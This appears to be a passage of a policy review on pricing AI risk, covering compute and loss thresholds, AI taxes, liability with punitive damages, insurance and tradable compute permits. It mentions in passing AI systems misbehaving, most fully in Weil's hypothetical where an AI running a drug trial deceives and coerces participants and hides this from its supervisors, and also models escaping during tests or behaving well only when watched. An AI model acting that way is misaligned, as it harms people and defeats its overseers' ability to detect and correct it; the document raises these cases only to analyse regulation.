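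METR's chart plots loss against release dates rather than compute, so it does not show how much of the acceleration came from better methods. The LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research and spare compute at once. If so, the steep part of the line, which covers only nine months, is partly catching up. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape might be an artefact of measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The blog's author doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test text, which comes from its own code, is small.

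Loss is also an awkward measure for a regulator because it can stay flat while capability rises. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. OpenAI made most of that progress after pretraining, through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and by training models to reason at length before they reply. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

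Loss is not a good replacement for compute. Pachocki proposed that each developer stop at agreed limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go on. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Loss also depends on the test text and on how a model splits it into tokens, so two companies' figures are not directly comparable. Loss does reflect better methods, which raw compute misses. A METR employee, speaking personally and quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, preferred it to compute for this reason.

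How compute is divided between stages of training has changed too. When governments first proposed compute thresholds, pretraining took roughly 99% of a model's training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 observers put the share of later training at 10% to 20% and expected it to grow. They cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used too little compute to fall under the leading American proposal.

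Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would become less effective if capability came instead from reasoning at the time of use. OpenAI's record up to 2025 supports this. But Caputo also thought that pretraining might be reaching its limits, and in 2026 pretraining began to improve faster. A regulator who had stopped monitoring it in 2025 would have missed that improvement.

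### Compute thresholds in law

Governments have used compute to decide which models deserve attention, and none of the main laws charges a price for it.

| Rule | Threshold | What it requires above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, reduction of serious risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
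| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and $100 million of compute | Safety plans and a duty of reasonable care | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, with heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Published safety plans and incident reports | Signed in 2025 |

In Europe, crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that a model is risky. The European Commission can change the threshold, and can designate a model below it as risky on other grounds, such as test results or 10,000 registered business users.

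Reviewers broadly agree that training-compute thresholds are not enough on their own. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that training compute "should not be used alone" and works best, if at all, as an easy-to-apply first filter. Of the more than 60 respondents to their draft, some thought compute thresholds necessary and others wanted a stronger rejection, but everyone who discussed the thresholds accepted that they had significant flaws. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* is more favourable, because compute is the one measure that a developer can estimate before training and an outsider can verify afterwards, but it too recommends using the threshold only as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that the European threshold and the revoked American one both ignore the compute used to run a model, and calls training thresholds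 necessary but not sufficient.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute, rather than starting from individual models. This avoids most of the accounting questions, since a company's total spending includes its failed runs and synthetic data. Bommasani and colleagues warn against thresholds based on company size, because DeepSeek was small but influential, while a huge retailer may only be experimenting with AI. That is a good argument against counting employees but a weaker one against counting AI spending. Neither kind of threshold would catch a small company with a cheap and dangerous biological model.

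### Unlike gases and unlike loans

Defenders of a compute price can reply that climate policy does not have a perfect unit either. Governments count methane and carbon dioxide together by converting methane into "carbon dioxide equivalent", and the conversion rate is open to dispute. Under the Paris Agreement's reporting rules, a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on the heat each gas traps over 100 years. Over 20 years the figure is about 80, because methane traps a lot of heat but mostly breaks down within a couple of decades. The ratio is about eight if the gases are compared by the dollar value of the damage they cause, which the EPA estimated in 2023 at $1,600 a tonne for methane and $190 for carbon dioxide.

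Governments can use a conversion rate even when experts disagree about it by a factor of ten. A regulator could likewise give each kind of training its own weight. The Biden administration's order did something similar when it set the threshold for biological models 1,000 times lower than the general one.

Experts who compare methane with carbon dioxide disagree mainly about how much weight to give to later decades. Scientists have measured how much heat methane traps and how long it lasts, and both gases do their damage by warming the planet. A weight for biological training would have to compare the chance of an engineered pandemic with the chance of, say, a model escaping human control, and nobody has measured either. The factor of 1,000 was an official's judgement. The heat a molecule of methane absorbs also stays the same from year to year, whereas a regulator would have to revise every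 weight for training as methods improved.

Bank regulation is a closer parallel, because it puts a number on risk. Under the first international rules, agreed in 1988, a bank had to hold capital worth 8% of a business loan, 4% of a mortgage and nothing for bonds issued by the governments of rich countries. These weights were crude, and some proved badly wrong. European banks could still hold Greek government bonds with no capital behind them shortly before Greece cut the bonds' face value by more than half in 2012. Regulators kept the system and adjusted it. They could do so because borrowers default every year, which provides evidence about which weights are too low, but there is no such record for an AI catastrophe.

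The more persuasive reply is that a unit can be useful without being a basis for a price. Under the American Clean Air Act, a new chemical plant that could emit 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant needs a permit, while many other kinds of plant need one only at 250 tons. Officials use these thresholds to decide which plants to review, without assuming that harm begins there. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law uses many such proxies, but object to compute because it is a proxy that keeps getting worse. Updating the threshold regularly would help. Some researchers would define it in "effective compute", which is adjusted for better algorithms as economists adjust prices for inflation, but they have not agreed on how to calculate it.

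A trigger can also tolerate much larger errors than a tax. In Europe, a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ are both above the threshold, so both developers have to test for serious risks. A tax on each FLOP would charge the second developer about 42 times as much as the first, before anyone had tested either model.

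## Taxes and liability modelled on the carbon price

A carbon tax charges for each tonne emitted. AI has no equivalent unit, but people have still proposed taxes on it, some to change what developers do and others to raise money. Liability also charges for harm, but a court sets the amount after the harm has happened.

### Taxes to slow development

Sammet and Wale (2023), in *data taxation a proposal for slowing down agi progress*, wanted to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. They did not want to harm narrow tools such as programs that read medical scans. A flat fee per byte of training data would hit those tools too, so their formula multiplies the data by the size of the model. The fee for a model with P parameters trained on D bytes is

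Φ(P, D) = max(P × D × γ − cap, 0)

where γ is the rate for that type of data and the cap exempts small models. Anyone who trains a model further pays the difference between the fees after and before:

tax = Φ(P, D after) − Φ(P, D before)

A developer therefore can't reduce its tax by training in many small steps. Sammet and Wale illustrated the formula by setting the cap at zero and choosing a tax of $1 billion for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. This implies a rate of $1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ per parameter per byte.

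| Model | Parameters | Training data | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45 terabytes | $1 billion |
| Cancer-Net SCb, which detects skin cancer | 800,000 | 7.2 gigabytes | $0.73 |

The $1 billion is about 200 times what GPT-3 cost to train. Sammet and Wale chose the figure to show how strongly the tax could deter large models. They did not base it on an estimate of harm, so the tax is not Pigouvian.

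The data tax is also close to a compute tax. Assuming six FLOP per parameter per token and about four bytes of English text per token, it is equivalent to roughly $85 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. Meta would have owed about $3.2 billion for its largest Llama 3.1 model. But the amount of data used is easier to dispute than the amount of compute. GPT-3's 45 terabytes were raw web text, which OpenAI filtered to about 570 gigabytes before training. If only the filtered text counted, the tax on GPT-3 would fall to $13 million.

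Commenters suggested that developers could train abroad, or split a model into parts and train each separately. If every part used all the data and the cap were zero, splitting would save nothing, because the fees for the parts would add up to the fee for the whole model. With a cap above zero, each part would get its own exemption. For example, if a model's fee before the exemption were 10 times the cap, the developer would owe nine times the cap for training it whole, but only five times the cap for training it as five equal parts.

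Also in 2023, Tyler Cowen posted *Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)*, in which Slesinsky proposed a small tax on each request a program sends to a language model. He compared it to the Tobin tax, a proposed levy on currency trades that would discourage speculation. A person chatting with an AI system sends few requests, and the model does nothing between them. The tax would make it expensive to run the model in a loop, where a program may send thousands of requests with nobody watching. Slesinsky also wanted a minimum reaction time, so that AI systems could not set off a chain of events faster than people could respond.

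Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, argued in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that taxing AI use would target the wrong activity. He thought that most use was beneficial and fairly safe, and that the greatest danger came from training ever larger models. A flat charge per request would even encourage larger models, because a one-cent charge raises the cost of a 0.1-cent request to a small model elevenfold but adds only 10% to a 10-cent request to a large one. A tax office also could not collect from people running free models on their own computers, or from an AI system that had escaped human control. Mowshowitz preferred a tax on training runs that rises faster than their size, or a tax on chips, which would also help governments track the chips.

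His objection to a flat charge still holds, though a charge proportional to compute would avoid it. His claim that the danger lies in training is now weaker, because reasoning models also gain capability during use, which a tax on training alone would miss.

### Taxes to raise money

The more easily people can avoid a tax by doing less harm, the better it changes their behaviour and the less money it raises. In the paint example, the tax on smoke produced the largest net gain but no revenue, because the factory fitted a filter. Sammet and Wale hoped that their data tax would slow AI and pay for a basic income, retraining and safety research. But if a $1 billion bill stops a company from training a model, the government collects nothing.

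In his interview with Gilson, Charles Jones suggested a tax on graphics chips (GPUs) to fund safety research. If American companies buy $300 billion of these chips a year, a 10% tax would raise at most $30 billion. That is a large sum for safety research, but only about a tenth of the $310 billion a year that Jones thinks can be justified. Raising the full amount this way would take a tax of more than 100%, which would sharply reduce chip sales and therefore the revenue.

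Faivre and Cen distinguish three purposes of an AI tax: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute costs and gains, and to pay for oversight. They consider four main kinds. An excise tax applies to a particular activity, such as a data centre's electricity use, and a consumption tax applies to sales of AI services. A payroll tax could be redesigned to replace revenue lost when AI takes over jobs, and a corporate tax could fall on unusually high profits.

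The choice of what to tax affects behaviour even within one industry. A tax on a data centre's electricity use gives its owner a reason to use less. A tax on the capacity it reserves gives the owner a reason to forecast demand accurately, which matters because utilities may pass the cost of unused capacity on to households.

The table compares these taxes with some other recent proposals.

| Proposal | What it would charge for | Main purpose |
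|---|---|---|
| Data tax | Parameters × training data | Slow development |
| Tax on requests | Each request to a model | Discourage unattended use |
| Tax on training runs | Model size, compute and data | Discourage the largest models |
| Chip tax | Graphics chips | Fund safety research |
| Token tax | Model use, at the point of sale | Protect government revenue |
| Electricity tax | Power used by data centres | Reduce or pay for local harm |
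| Senator Bernie Sanders's wealth fund bill | Stock in large AI companies, once | Share the gains with the public |

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose the token tax in *Token Taxes* because they worry that AI will erode the tax base by replacing workers. The tax is the same on a token of malware as on a token of a cake recipe, but that doesn't matter for raising revenue, which depends on how much AI people use and not on how dangerous it is.

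American politicians have mostly been interested in revenue and data centres. Faivre and Cen also list Senator Mark Kelly's plan for a fund to support workers and infrastructure, and a new Virginia tax on data centres' electricity use, apparently the first of its kind in the United States. None of the proposals they list would charge developers for catastrophic risk. Taxes have one political advantage, which is that the Senate can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes.

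### When expensive compute makes AI less safe

A compute tax gives companies a reason to build less capable models, but also to do less safety research, since that uses compute too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) works out which effect is larger.

In their model, companies compete for a prize. Each buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. If a company spends x on performance and y on safety, then

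performance: p = B × x^β

safety: s = A × y^α × p^(−θ)

B and A measure how productive the company is at each task, and β and α measure how quickly the results improve with more compute. The last parameter, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make an AI model safe as its performance rises. A company's chance of winning the prize is its share of total performance, and its chance of not causing a disaster is s/(1 + s). In the main version of the economic model, any company can cause a disaster, which destroys the prize and harms them all.

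When the companies are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if, and only if,

θ > α/β

Suppose a tax leads each company to halve both kinds of spending. Halving y divides safety by 2^α, while the drop in performance multiplies it by 2^(θβ). The table shows the result for two companies that each start with a 90% chance of not causing a disaster, when α and β are both 0.5.

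| θ | Chance of no disaster before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 78% |
| 1 | 81% | 81% |
| 2 | 81% | 86% |

The tax helps if more capable models are much harder to make safe. If they are only slightly harder to make safe, the tax does harm, because companies do less safety research and this reduces safety more than building weaker models improves it.

Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly with size, and suggest that cheaper compute might then increase safety. But that study tested whether early chatbots gave harmful answers, which is much easier to check than whether an advanced model is deceiving its developers.

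The compute tax has the same flaw as the tax on tins of paint, and may be worse because it also makes safety research more expensive. Exempting safety research would remove this problem if auditors could tell which compute a company used for it, but companies would have a strong incentive to label their other compute as safety research.

Jensen and colleagues also examined subsidies. If one company gets a large enough subsidy, its rivals can no longer compete, so it can concentrate on safety and the risk of disaster falls towards zero, but a small subsidy can increase the risk. The very large subsidy works only because the prize in the model is fixed. A company that profits from every improvement in performance would keep pursuing better performance even without rivals.

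Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model exactly, so they checked these results by computer for many combinations of parameters, which gives less certainty than a mathematical proof. Companies in the model also cannot leave the race. A heavy tax might drive out the weaker ones, which could reduce the pressure on the rest to cut corners.

### Developers who underestimate the risk

A carbon tax gives polluters a reason to cut emissions whatever they believe about the climate. A coal company whose owners think global warming is a hoax pays the same tax per tonne as everyone else. A charge that depends on future harm gives no such reason for caution to an AI developer who expects no harm, because that developer expects to pay nothing.

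Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, studied this problem with a model of one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release a product to everyone or test it on a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. In the second period, the developer releases or withdraws the product. The harm grows with the number of users and falls on the whole population. The model assumes that the developer is at least as optimistic about the harm as everyone else.

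Suppose releasing a product would earn its developer $50 million but might cause $1 billion of harm to others. The regulator puts the probability of harm at 10%, and the developer puts it at 2%.

| | Regulator's view | Developer's view |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected harm | $100 million | $20 million |
| Expected result of release | Loss of $50 million | Gain of $30 million |

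Suppose an AI product could cause $1 billion in harm, and the developer puts the probability at 2% while the regulator puts it at 10%. If the government charges for harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay $20 million and releases the product. A $100 million tax in advance, based on the regulator's estimate, would prevent the release. If both put the probability at 10%, either charge would prevent the release.

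However, the advance tax still leads to too much testing. Suppose a successful test would show for certain whether the product is harmful. The developer believes there is a 98% chance that the test will clear a product worth $50 million, so the result is worth $49 million to him on average. The regulator puts the chance at 90%, which makes the result worth $45 million. The developer therefore wants more testers than the regulator does, although each one exposes the public to some risk.

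The model gives the best number of testers as

κ × (α × Λ × N / κ)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ, the number that guarantees a result. N is the population, and Λ is the ratio of the expected benefit of the information to the cost of supplying the product to one more tester. Here α, which is unrelated to the α in Jensen's model, measures how the chance of a result grows with the number of testers. If α is 0.5, the number of testers rises with the square of Λ. The developer in the example would want 19% more testers than the regulator. If the regulator put the probability of harm at 50% instead of 10%, the developer would want almost four times as many.

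A regulator who knew the developer's beliefs could adjust the tax to correct this. But the adjustment would be larger for an optimist, so developers would pretend to be pessimists. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator control release directly, either by allowing it immediately or by limiting the product to a test of a given size and using the result to approve or withdraw it. The limit applies whatever the developer believes, so the regulator does not need to know those beliefs. The policy also works when a company cannot pay more than its revenue, a constraint that further weakens a charge imposed after the harm.

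The regulator still has to estimate the harm. Final approval is the easier decision, because the regulator only has to judge whether the expected harm exceeds the benefit. Choosing the best size of test takes as much information as setting a tax. The result also depends on using society's beliefs as the standard, so a developer who is right that the risk is low will lose a valuable product.

The result applies only to taxes that charge the same amount for each user, so it does not show that taxes can never work. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax that confiscates all revenue from anyone who breaks the limits would achieve the same outcome, but such a tax is effectively a ban.

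The more serious limitation is the assumption that tests are small and reversible. A regulator can withdraw a social media app that turns out to spread false rumours, but could not withdraw a model that escaped during a test. A model that behaved well only during tests would pass them. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI agents have already raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing.

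### Liability as a price charged after the harm

Liability is a charge that a court imposes for harm after it happens. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor and the leading advocate of liability for AI, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that a tax suits carbon and liability suits AI. Economists can estimate how much a tonne of carbon dioxide adds to climate damage, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power plant. With AI, nobody can say how much one training run adds to the risk, but investigators can often trace harm to a particular system and the company behind it.

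Under current American law, an outsider harmed by an AI system would usually have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, points out that reasonable care does not include declining to build the system. He would apply strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

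Strict liability covers harm that a company can afford to pay for. To cover larger risks, Weil would use punitive damages, which a court adds to the victims' compensation. In his example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug badly harms 100 participants, who sue.

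1. Each participant suffered $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million.
2. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected loss is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
3. The court awards this $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million to each participant.

The company pays $2.01 billion in total, almost all of it for a catastrophe that did not happen. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the full version of Weil's argument, discusses sending part of such damages to an AI safety fund.

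American courts would not make this award today. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to one. He thinks that state courts can change the rules on malice, but that legislation is more likely to succeed.

The jury would also need to estimate the 0.2%. If it chose 0.02%, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million, and if it chose 2%, they would rise to $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is an advantage over a tax set before release, but the failure of one drug trial is weak evidence about the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. A rule that only requires safety tests does not need such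 a precise estimate.

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. Companies would then have to pay for the risk in advance instead of after the harm. The requirement also partly addresses developers' optimism, because a company that thinks its model is harmless still has to convince an insurer, which will lose money if the company is wrong. Insurance has this effect only if developers are liable for the harm, because an insurer pays only what its customer owes. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, made this point when California's advisers suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs.

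Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had already proposed similar charges in 2016 for experiments that make viruses more contagious or deadly in order to study them. They argued that the price of such research should include the expected cost of an accident. Laboratories could buy insurance against causing a pandemic, or the government could estimate the cost and charge them for it.

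Estimates for research on dangerous flu viruses show how hard it is to put a price on catastrophic risk. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated that a year of this work in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. At $10 million a life, the charge would be between $20 billion and $14 trillion a year, enough to end the research. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did such experiments, put the expected time between laboratory-caused pandemics at more than 33 billion years. Even if each pandemic killed a billion people, the charge would be at most about $300,000 a year. The estimates differed this much even though the researchers had records of past laboratory accidents and pandemics, which have no equivalent for an AI catastrophe.

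### When the harm is too large to pay for

A company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets takes a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only 0.2% of $100 billion, or $200 million. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay a judgment "judgment-proof". In the worst case, no victims or courts would survive, so nobody could bring a claim.

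Punitive damages for near misses are meant to solve this problem by charging for the catastrophe before it happens, but they can do so only if near misses are common enough. If H is the expected loss from the catastrophe and q is the chance of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit, the damages D should satisfy

q × D = H, or D = H/q

The $2 billion in Weil's example is therefore the right price only if a near miss is certain. If one such system in ten has a near miss, the damages should be $20 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as a sum that insurers could feasibly cover, wholly or mostly. If only one in 100 has a near miss, the damages should be $200 billion, which would bankrupt many companies and again leave most of the risk unpaid for.

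The method fails completely for a substantial risk of extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-10,000 risk of extinction has an expected cost of $8 trillion. No company could pay that, even if a near miss were certain to happen.

Weil accepts that liability works badly if developers expect few near misses. In a comment below his summary, he also accepts that companies might learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe less likely. He would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. That is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate another quantity. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) doubts that courts could find small harms that reliably indicate a catastrophic risk, or that such an indirect signal would make developers much more careful.

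*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government insure these risks instead and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. A government could compensate the victims of a disaster that costs a few hundred billion dollars when private insurers could not, but, as the paper acknowledges, even a government could not pay for human extinction. For extinction risk, the premium would in effect be a Pigouvian tax, and the government would need the same missing estimate of marginal damage to set it.

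Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. Since 1957 American law has required reactor operators to carry insurance up to a limit and has capped their liability above it. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar system for AI events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would have strict but limited liability and would have to insure against it. Trout expects the insurers to monitor developers, model the risks and lobby for stricter safety rules. Weil objects to the limit because developers would stop paying for risk at the point where it matters most. He adds that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an AI system of any capability safe. His objection is persuasive if the aim is to deter catastrophe rather than compensate victims, though even without a legal cap a company cannot pay more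 than its assets are worth.

Liability also misses harm that no court would blame on the company that started it. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI rushes out a dangerous system to stay ahead. The victims might sue OpenAI, but they could not plausibly win against Meta.

### Liability proposals in 2026

In September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that ordinary liability law could deal with the dangers of AI. "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," he wrote, according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. But existing law has the gaps Weil describes, and even he would use regulation to fill those that remained after reform.

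In October Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Another draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which is closer to what Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

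The European Union withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, and Jahangir reports that recent incidents have led to new calls for one. A broader directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, makes software companies strictly liable when a defective product injures people or damages their property. Companies must compensate victims for harm that has happened, but the directive does not charge them for near misses.

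## Tradable permits for compute

A tax or the threat of a lawsuit leaves each developer to decide how much to build. Under cap-and-trade, the government fixes the total and trading determines who uses it. Joel Christoph proposed this for compute in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026). He thinks compute is easier to regulate than carbon because cloud companies already meter and bill it by the chip-hour.

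### How the permits would work

1. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and signs of capability.
2. It caps the total compute available for those runs in a given period.
3. It auctions permits, each of which covers a fixed amount of compute.
4. Independent evaluators give each developer a risk multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits it needs.
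5. Developers can buy permits from each other.
6. The regulator audits at random and punishes repeated cheating more heavily.

Suppose each permit covers 10²⁴ FLOP and the regulator auctions 1,000 of them for the year. Two firms each want to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Firm A has strong safeguards and firm B has weak ones.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk multiplier | 0.8 | 1.5 |
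| Permits needed for the planned run | 400 | 750 |
| Permits bought at auction | 500 | 500 |
| Permits after A sells 100 to B | 400 | 600 |
| Largest run the firm can now do | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

At $1 million a permit, B would have to spend another $150 million to train the model it planned. If B improved its safeguards enough to lower its multiplier to 1.2, its 600 permits would cover the whole run. The multiplier therefore gives B a reason to spend up to $150 million on safety. This is the proposal's main advantage over a plain compute tax, which can make developers cut safety research along with other spending.

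With the multiplier, the number of permits also does not fix the amount of compute. If both firms had a multiplier of 0.8, the same 1,000 permits would allow 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be acceptable if the multipliers measured risk accurately, but evaluators would have to set them before each model existed. They could examine a developer's security, plans and earlier models but not test the new one.

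Random audits work by making cheating unprofitable. If B could save $150 million by hiding part of its run, and auditors checked one run in ten, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion. A carbon regulator can make up for some undetected cheating by tightening the next cap, but a tighter cap would not help if the undetected run had produced the dangerous model. However, only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A regulator could therefore audit every declared run and keep the random checks for data centres that had declared none.

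Christoph would spend part of the auction revenue on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. He concedes that "compute is not harm" and would use permits alongside model evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular applications. He expects it to be hard to define high-stakes runs, to stop developers from splitting their work to stay below the threshold, and to keep governments from using the monitoring for surveillance. He points out that carbon markets took years to calibrate, and argues that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". That claim is too strong, since Jensen and colleagues found that more expensive compute can raise the risk of disaster.

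### Permits to save energy

Two other researchers proposed a cap-and-trade scheme for AI in 2026, but theirs is meant to reduce energy use and help smaller companies compete. It would limit the power that companies use to run models for customers. Training would be exempt, because the researchers feared that a cap on all compute would damage research. Governments would give the allowances away so that companies would not move abroad to avoid paying. Each company's allowance would be

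A = O × B × C

where O is its recent output in FLOP, B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and C is an adjustment for companies that need help. A company that uses E watts per FLOP can then carry out A/E FLOP. If C is 1 and the company needs only half the benchmark power, it can double its output or sell half its allowance.

The researchers also proved that companies in a simple model use fewer FLOP under the scheme. In the model, a company that uses x FLOP has a remaining error of x^(−k) and pays a for each FLOP. Without permits, its best choice is

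x = (k / a)^(1/(k + 1))

and if permits trade at a price of b per FLOP, its best choice is

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

If k is 1 and a permit costs three times as much as the computing itself, the company halves its use. Even a company with spare allowances would do this, because every FLOP it performs uses up an allowance it could have sold. The size of the allowance does not appear in the second formula, so a tax of b would have the same effect. The permit price is a given in the model, but in a real market it would depend on the cap.

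A scheme like this suits energy use, because a kilowatt-hour from the same power station causes the same pollution whichever company uses it. A company that halves the power it uses per FLOP does what the scheme is meant to encourage, but its models are as capable as before, and it can run twice as many copies on the same allowance. A developer that trained a dangerous model and kept it for its own research would need no allowance for the training, and might need none for the research.

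Christoph's permits have the opposite gap and would do little to save energy. The blogger felipecalerof writes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that final training runs use only about 10% of AI companies' research and development compute. Many other organisations also use AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

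### When a limit is better than a tax

If a government knew every firm's costs, it could reach the same result with a tax or a limit. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out which does less damage when the government gets the costs wrong.

Suppose a government wants factories to cut pollution. It expects the 50th tonne of cuts to cost $50 and each further tonne to cost $1 more than the last, but all these costs are equally likely to turn out $10 higher or $10 lower. It believes that cutting the 50th tonne avoids $50 of harm. It can order a cut of 50 tonnes or charge a tax of $50 a tonne. Under the tax, the factories will cut 40 tonnes if costs are high and 60 if they are low. The table shows how much each policy loses compared with the best possible cut.

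| Harm avoided by each further tonne cut | Best cut, in tonnes | Loss from the limit | Loss from the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $50 | 40 or 60 | $50 | $0 |
| $1 less than the last | 45 or 55 | $25 | $25 |
| $4 less than the last | 48 or 52 | $10 | $160 |

In the last row, marginal damage is steep, so the right amount of pollution hardly depends on costs. The tax misses it by eight tonnes and the limit by only two. In general, the advantage of the tax is

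σ² × (c − d) / 2c²

where σ² is the variance of the error in costs (100 in the example), c is the slope of marginal abatement cost, and d is the slope of marginal damage. The tax is better if c is larger than d, and the limit is better if d is larger. Weitzman gave the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of planes. Offering airlines a price would produce them at the lowest cost, but too few might come, so it is better to order the right number.

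For carbon dioxide, most economists who have applied this rule prefer a tax. One year's emissions add little to the stock already in the air, so marginal damage is nearly flat over the range a year's policy can affect. Newell and Pizer's *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* found that a price would bring several times the net benefit of a limit. *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* disputes this ranking, because a new technology that makes abatement cheaper has lasting effects, which also change the damage from today's emissions.

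### If the danger begins at a threshold

felipecalerof applies the rule to AI and concludes that limits suit sudden dangers, such as losing control of a model, while taxes suit harms that grow smoothly, such as unemployment. This is right if people know roughly where the danger begins. If the threshold lies somewhere between 4 and 6, as in one of the earlier examples, a limit just below 4 is clearly better than a tax. But if it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, marginal damage is flat, and Weitzman's rule favours a tax.

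Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, faced the same problem with warming. He changed the damage function in an early version of DICE so that warming of less than 3 °C did almost no harm and warming of more than 4 °C destroyed the economy. The best limit on emissions was then worth over $600 billion more than the best tax. But each policy was worth more than $34 trillion compared with doing nothing, so the choice between them affected less than 2% of the gain. With the ordinary, gently rising damage function, the tax was worth $138 billion and the limit only $20 billion.

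The limit did no better against catastrophe because it applied to emissions, while the threshold was in degrees of warming. Nobody knew exactly how much warming a tonne of carbon would cause, so even a limit had to be stricter than necessary in most cases. A limit on compute would have the same weakness, since the danger depends on capability, which compute only partly determines. Pizer concluded that avoiding the catastrophe matters much more than avoiding it efficiently, but that applies only to a policy strong enough to avoid it. In his model, the catastrophic threshold raised the best carbon tax for 2060 from $30 to more than $500 per tonne of carbon.

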